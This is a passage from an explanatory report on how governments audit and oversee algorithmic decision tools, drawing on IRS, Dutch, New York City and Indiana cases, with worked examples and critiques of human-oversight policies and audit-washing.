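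The change has been slow and partial. The health department first let assessors reopen and amend completed assessments. Sector experts called this a "workaround" in The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing*. An assessor who disagrees with a result may have to change the answers to get a different result, and an auditor could mistake the disagreement for a data-entry correction. In late October 2026 assessors still couldn't replace a result, and the government expected to open a new review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026).

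Indiana responded more quickly to problems with interRAI, an assessment tool that case managers began using in January 2026. The tool helps determine whether disabled people qualify for Medicaid waivers, which pay for care at home instead of in an institution. Denials surged, and advocates questioned the tool's accuracy. Indiana Capital Chronicle's *Indiana reviews Medicaid waiver assessments amid scrutiny of new tool* (2026) reports that on 31 August the state agency paused decisions on assessments awaiting its review so that it could check whether case managers were using the tool consistently. The agency ordered new assessments for people with pending denials, sent mentors and specially trained assessors to work alongside the case managers, and resumed decisions in early October.

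The agency kept the tool and attributed the variation to the case managers. That may be right, but the Arc of Indiana, a disability-rights group, was still asking how the agency turns assessment answers into eligibility decisions. If that step is at fault, better assessors will produce the same wrong denials. The agency also started rescinding denials for people who had appealed or raised concerns. Someone who accepted a wrong denial in March without complaint might never be reassessed, so the benefits office should reopen all 800 refusals without waiting for claimants to ask.

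## What published audits have revealed and missed

Public auditors in the United States and the Netherlands have examined AI that affects people's taxes, benefits and job applications. They mostly checked whether an organisation had the right documents and procedures, so their work resembles a management-system audit more than an oversight audit. Auditors in New York also judged a set of cases again, but a regulator, not an operator using AI, had made the original decisions.

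### The US tax agency

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) uses AI to help choose which tax returns its staff should examine. *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025), by the agency's watchdog, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), looks at how well this worked in three projects. In one, a model sorts individual tax returns, a job staff used to do by hand. The IRS moved 14 of those staff to examinations and estimated that the extra examinations could produce $26.1 million a year in additional tax.

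The IRS had no process for checking whether its models did better than the methods they replaced. The simplest check would have been for the staff and the model to sort the same returns for a few months before the IRS reassigned the staff.

The IRS tracks its "no-change rate", the share of examinations that end without any change to the return. A high rate suggests that examiners are wasting their time and bothering honest taxpayers. For partnerships, the rate rose from 44% for the 2014 tax year to 47% for 2021, according to TIGTA (2026). These figures cover all partnership examinations, however the IRS chose them, so the rise doesn't show that AI made the selection worse. Examinations that find nothing also tend to finish sooner, so the rate for recent years may fall as longer examinations close.

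The no-change rate also covers only examined returns, so it stays the same when a model passes over a dishonest one. The IRS estimates that people and businesses underreported $542 billion in tax for 2021, but the no-change rate can't show how much of that was in returns the models passed over. Examining some returns at random, as the IRS does in its National Research Program, is a better way to find out.

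In September 2026 TIGTA published a second audit, which Targeted News Service lists as *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Practices*. This time the auditors compared the IRS's practices with M-25-21, the federal memorandum on high-impact AI. The trade publication ExecutiveGov reports that they examined five high-impact uses that help the IRS select cases and all draw on the same data warehouse. Two had no documented impact assessment, which should describe a system's purpose, the quality of its data and its possible effects. The IRS had assessed the other three under older guidance.

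IRS staff told the auditors they had checked the quality of the data, but four of the five AI uses had no testing documents, according to FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds*. Staff may have done the checks, but without documents auditors can't tell how careful they were.

More troublingly, the warehouse's own web page advises users not to rely on its data in place of the source systems for operational decisions, and choosing whom to examine seems to be one. Auditors could have checked whether this harmed taxpayers by comparing the warehouse's figures with the originals for a few hundred selected returns. The reported findings concern documents and procedures, so they don't show whether the IRS selected anyone because of a wrong figure, or whether examiners notice when the AI sends them a poor case.

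The findings are also weak evidence about the rest of the IRS, which had 225 AI uses in its inventory in December 2025. The five uses in the audit weren't a random sample, since they shared a purpose and a source of data. Even a random sample of five would have been too small, because two failures in five are compatible with a true failure rate from about 5% to 85%.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that the IRS had left several AI tools out of its inventory. IRS officials said contractors supplied these tools to help build criminal cases. The IRS also began developing a system to spot possible insider threats among users of its systems in November 2022, but the system didn't appear in the inventory until June 2025. Auditors who choose systems from an inventory will miss any it omits, which is a serious problem when those systems help build criminal cases.

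The IRS agreed with both recommendations in TIGTA's 2026 report. It had introduced standard procedures for evaluating data quality on 13 July, about ten weeks before the report came out. It promised to finish the impact assessments by November, seven months after the federal deadline. Under M-25-21, agencies must stop using high-impact AI that doesn't comply, but TIGTA did not recommend that the IRS stop using any of its AI.

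Agreement doesn't guarantee quick action, either. The IRS had also accepted the 2025 recommendations, two of them subject to staffing and new Treasury guidance. TIGTA's *IRS Could Leverage Examination Results*, an entry on a federal website that tracks such reports, still listed the recommendations as open in January 2026. GAO reports that the IRS's research unit had meanwhile lost 63 employees who worked on AI. IRS policy now calls for independent reviews of all high-impact uses, but the agency will need people to carry them out.

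### Nine Dutch algorithms

The Netherlands Court of Audit published *An Audit of 9 Algorithms Used by the Dutch Government* in 2022. It checked whether each algorithm met basic requirements on governance, data and models, privacy, and IT security. Three algorithms met them all, while the other six failed at least one, which exposed the government to risks such as poor control over an algorithm's performance, bias, data leaks and unauthorised access. The police, for instance, were not checking for bias in a system that predicts where and when crimes are likely.

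This kind of audit can find faults that a sample of decisions would miss. For example, a former contractor might still be able to log in and change an algorithm's settings. If nobody has misused the login yet, reviewers might reopen 600 claims and find nothing wrong, but an auditor who checks the list of active accounts could find the problem in an afternoon.

The Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine Dutch government algorithms and found that three met its basic requirements. Meeting those requirements isn't evidence that officials made the right decisions with the algorithms. The Court also chose the nine itself, so the two-thirds failure rate can't be generalized to all Dutch government algorithms.

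In a broader follow-up, *Focus on AI in Central Government* (2024), the Court asked 70 government organisations what AI they used. They reported 433 systems, though the true number may be higher because the Court relied on what they told it. The organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of these systems. Only about 5% appeared in the government's public register of algorithms, so citizens usually could not have used it to find out whether AI had affected a decision.

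### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and tell candidates about the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, says enforcement began on 5 July 2023. Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* describes the law's purpose as making employers account openly for how their systems treat the actual population of job seekers.

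A bias audit checks whether a tool favours applicants of a particular sex, race or ethnicity. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate to get an "impact ratio". If a tool selects 50% of men and 40% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. The ratio doesn't measure how well the tool chooses applicants, so a tool that picked them by lottery would score close to 1 for every large group. The audit also leaves out age and disability.

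The result depends on whose applicants the auditor counts. The city's rules allow one audit to combine data from several employers that use the same tool, which can hide a problem at one of them. In this invented example, the combined ratio looks excellent although the smaller employer's tool selects women half as often as men:

| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
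| Large employer | 5,000 of 10,000 | 5,000 of 10,000 | 1.00 |
| Small employer | 500 of 1,000 | 250 of 1,000 | 0.50 |
| Combined | 5,500 of 11,000 | 5,250 of 11,000 | 0.95 |

Few employers seem to have published an audit. For *Null Compliance* (2024), student investigators looked for the required documents from 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers had not necessarily broken the law, because they may not have used a tool it covers.

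Employers have a lot of room to decide for themselves whether New York City's AI hiring law applies to them. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's account, explains that the law applies only if an employer relies exclusively on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human judgement. An employer whose recruiters glance at every score could conclude that people make its decisions and that it needs no audit. Someone would have to examine what the recruiters do to check this claim, and an employer that considers itself exempt has little reason to arrange that.

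In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how well New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) had enforced Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* notes that DCWP committed to adopting most of the audit's recommendations.

Part of this audit worked much like an oversight audit, because the Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same 32 published bias audits that DCWP had already reviewed. DCWP had found one problem, and the auditors found at least 17 potential problems. Some of the 17 may not be violations, and one company may account for several, but the gap is far too large to be explained by a few borderline judgements. According to DLA Piper, the auditors found that DCWP's staff had not used the department's own enforcement workbook or consulted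 the city's technology office. The department's own count of problems made compliance look nearly perfect and would not have revealed this.

The auditors also tested the city's complaint line and found that 75% of their calls about hiring tools never reached DCWP. A vendor's blog, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, says that staff routed three of 12 calls correctly and that the department received only two complaints in two years. If there were 12 calls, the true share of misrouted calls could be between about 43% and 95%. Enforcement of the law depends on complaints, so even a 43% loss would weaken it.

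A Comptroller newsletter reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025) says job applicants often don't know when employers use AI to screen them. Applicants who don't know about a tool can't complain about it. The newsletter adds that DCWP had trouble identifying violations when employers didn't disclose their use of AI or publish an audit. The Comptroller's second reading of the 32 audits couldn't solve this problem, because it also covered only employers that had published something. Neither review reopened an application to check whether the employer had rejected a suitable person.

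An earlier audit by the Comptroller's office shows that public agencies can also be unsure what the rules cover. Auditors examined New York State's offices for ageing, prisons, motor vehicles and transport, and found confusion about which tools counted as AI, according to *State audit warns of major gaps in oversight as AI spreads* (2025). Public Personnel Law's *New York State Needs Better Oversight* (2025) reports that one agency had never tested the accuracy of the voice recognition it used to confirm people's identities. This finding is serious but doesn't include an error rate, which would have required a set of recordings from known speakers and impostors.

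### What a larger sample wouldn't fix

Even if these audits had covered more systems or cases, they would still have missed some faults, because those faults affect which cases are recorded, what counts as a right answer, or how people behave during an audit.

#### People who never reach an operator

Suppose the benefits office's online form automatically rejects 3,000 incomplete applications a quarter, and 1,000 of those applicants would have qualified if someone had phoned them for the missing page. The 40,000 claims in the decision log don't include these rejections, so auditors could reopen every claim, find every wrong decision in the log, and still miss all 1,000 applicants.

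The auditors need a second list of people, which could come from the form's records. They could phone 200 rejected applicants at random and check whether they qualified. This wouldn't reach anyone who gave up before entering a phone number, or who never applied because a neighbour said the system refuses everybody. Charities and advice centres may know some of these people and can tell the auditors where to look, though they can't supply an error rate.

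#### An unlawful rule or the wrong goal

Auditors who apply an unlawful rule will count unlawful decisions as correct. For years the Dutch tax authority made parents repay their entire childcare benefit if they had paid slightly too little of their own share of the costs, and the country's highest administrative court accepted this until October 2019. Reviewers who checked those demands against the accepted rule would have judged most of them correct. Robodebt's income averaging would also have passed a review that checked only the arithmetic. Auditors should therefore ask an independent lawyer to examine the rule before they use it to judge cases, although the Dutch example shows that lawyers and courts can also be wrong for years.

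A lawful system can also be designed around a bad target. Suppose one model selects 100 tax returns with small, obvious mistakes, and examiners recover $200 from each. The no-change rate, which is the share of examined returns that need no correction, is 0%, and the agency collects $20,000. Another model selects 100 complicated returns, of which 60 need no correction and 40 yield $50,000 each. The no-change rate is 60%, but the agency collects $2 million. Auditors who measured success by the no-change rate would recommend the first model.

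The goal used to select cases can also affect who gets examined. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2023) estimated that the IRS examined Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. They identified one possible cause as the IRS trying to limit the share of examinations that end with no change to the tax owed. The disparity would have remained even if examiners had handled every selected return correctly.

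#### Auditors who make the same mistake as the AI

Suppose a training manual at the benefits office wrongly counts travel allowances as income, and the supplier, the operators and the auditors all learned from it. The manual causes 800 wrong refusals a quarter that all three consider correct, so the auditors estimate 1,584 wrong decisions when the true number is around 2,384. A larger sample would make the auditors more confident in the wrong number by narrowing the interval around it.

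Reviewers in this case need a different source of information, because they would reach the same wrong answer even if the AI's recommendation were hidden from them. An IRS auditor who checked the AI's choices against the data warehouse would repeat any mistake in it, but might catch the mistake by checking the original tax return. The benefits office could give some claims to a lawyer who represents claimants and has never used the office's manual. The lawyer may be too generous, but each disagreement would give the auditors something specific to investigate.

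#### Staff who know about the audit

Even auditors who draw claims from every week can't observe how operators would work without audits. The office could get some idea by reopening claims from the quarter before it announced its first audit. If the error rate was 6% then and 4% afterwards, the audits may have made operators more careful, but the supplier may also have improved the software.

Extra care is welcome if it lasts and leads to better decisions, but people may concentrate on whatever the auditors count. The IRS now has a good reason to document its data checks, so the next audit will probably find more documents, whether or not the checks have improved. Auditors could repeat a few of the checks and compare the results with what the documents record.

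### Can oversight make a bad system look acceptable?

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, makes a more basic objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He reviewed 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some require that officials be free to depart from the algorithm, and others require "meaningful" human involvement.

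Green argues that these policies rely on people to oversee algorithms, which the evidence suggests they mostly can't do. People struggle to judge an algorithm's accuracy, often follow bad advice, and can introduce errors and biases of their own when they override the algorithm. The policies therefore provide little protection. They can even legitimise a faulty system, because an agency can answer any criticism by pointing to the official who makes the final decision. That official may also be blamed when something goes wrong.

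He wants an agency to show, before it uses an algorithm, that the algorithm is suitable for the decision and that there is evidence people can oversee it in the proposed way. The public should then be able to review this justification, and the agency should not go ahead without democratic approval. This moves the burden of proof from the algorithm's critics to the agency. He doesn't conclude that agencies should let algorithms decide alone.

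The evidence for the first half of his argument is fairly strong. The bail judge in Wisconsin made about as many errors with the scores as without them, and the Joint Research Centre's recruiters and bankers followed a discriminatory AI as readily as a fair one. But it isn't true of everyone. The child-abuse hotline's staff, who had information beyond the score, recognised many wrong scores. A policy could require agencies to give operators such information.

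It is harder to test whether promising human oversight leads agencies to adopt bad systems they would otherwise reject. Under New York City's hiring law, an employer can avoid an audit by giving enough weight to human judgement, or by saying that it does. VioGén's defenders could likewise point out that police officers were free to raise a score. These cases show that organisations can use human oversight as an excuse, but not how often it leads agencies to adopt bad systems. To estimate that, researchers would have to compare similar agencies with and without oversight policies.

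#### The same charge against audits

Michael Power, an accounting scholar, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that audits often become "rituals of verification", which reassure people whether or not they uncover much. Goodman and Trehu (2022) similarly warn in *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* that weak or badly defined algorithmic audits can give cover to harmful systems.

Real cases support this charge. HireVue controlled both the scope and the publicity of the audit it paid for. Australian ministers used an Ombudsman's report to defend Robodebt. In New York, an applicant who read one of the 32 published bias audits might reasonably have believed that the city had checked it properly, and so could have been less likely to complain than if the employer had published nothing.

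People who favour published, independent audits reply that nobody can contest a fault they don't know about. Their best evidence comes from software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) reported that products from three named companies, IBM, Microsoft and Megvii, made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) tested newer versions of these products and found that error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit hadn't named, still had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for this group.

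The results suggest that being named in public put pressure on the companies, but a comparison of five companies isn't an experiment, and the three that improved might have done so anyway. Unlike auditors hired by a company, these auditors chose which companies to audit and published the results without their permission. Critics can argue that a more accurate product is easier to sell to the police, and that an audit of error rates can't settle whether the police should use it.

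The government audits have had mixed results. The IRS changed its data procedures before TIGTA published its findings, and DCWP agreed to interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. But by April 2026, New York City had only partly carried out the Comptroller's 2023 recommendations on the city's own use of AI, according to City & State (2026). Some of the city's risk assessments were still voluntary, and it still relied on agencies to report which AI tools they used. The public knows about this slow progress because the Comptroller followed up and published the result.

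The two sides disagree partly because they compare audits with different alternatives. If an agency would otherwise have to drop a bad system, an audit that helps keep it in use does harm. If the agency would use the system anyway, even a limited audit gives claimants, journalists and legislators some evidence. It therefore matters a great deal whether the auditors can recommend stopping the system and whether anyone has to respond to them in public.

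Applying Green's test would also be useful to the benefits office. Its auditors estimate that operators catch 71% of the AI's errors across all claims, which is some evidence that people can oversee the system. But in all 27 wrong decisions the auditors found on claims with irregular incomes, operators had accepted the AI's recommendation. The office couldn't honestly defend the AI's recommendations on those claims by saying that a person checks them.
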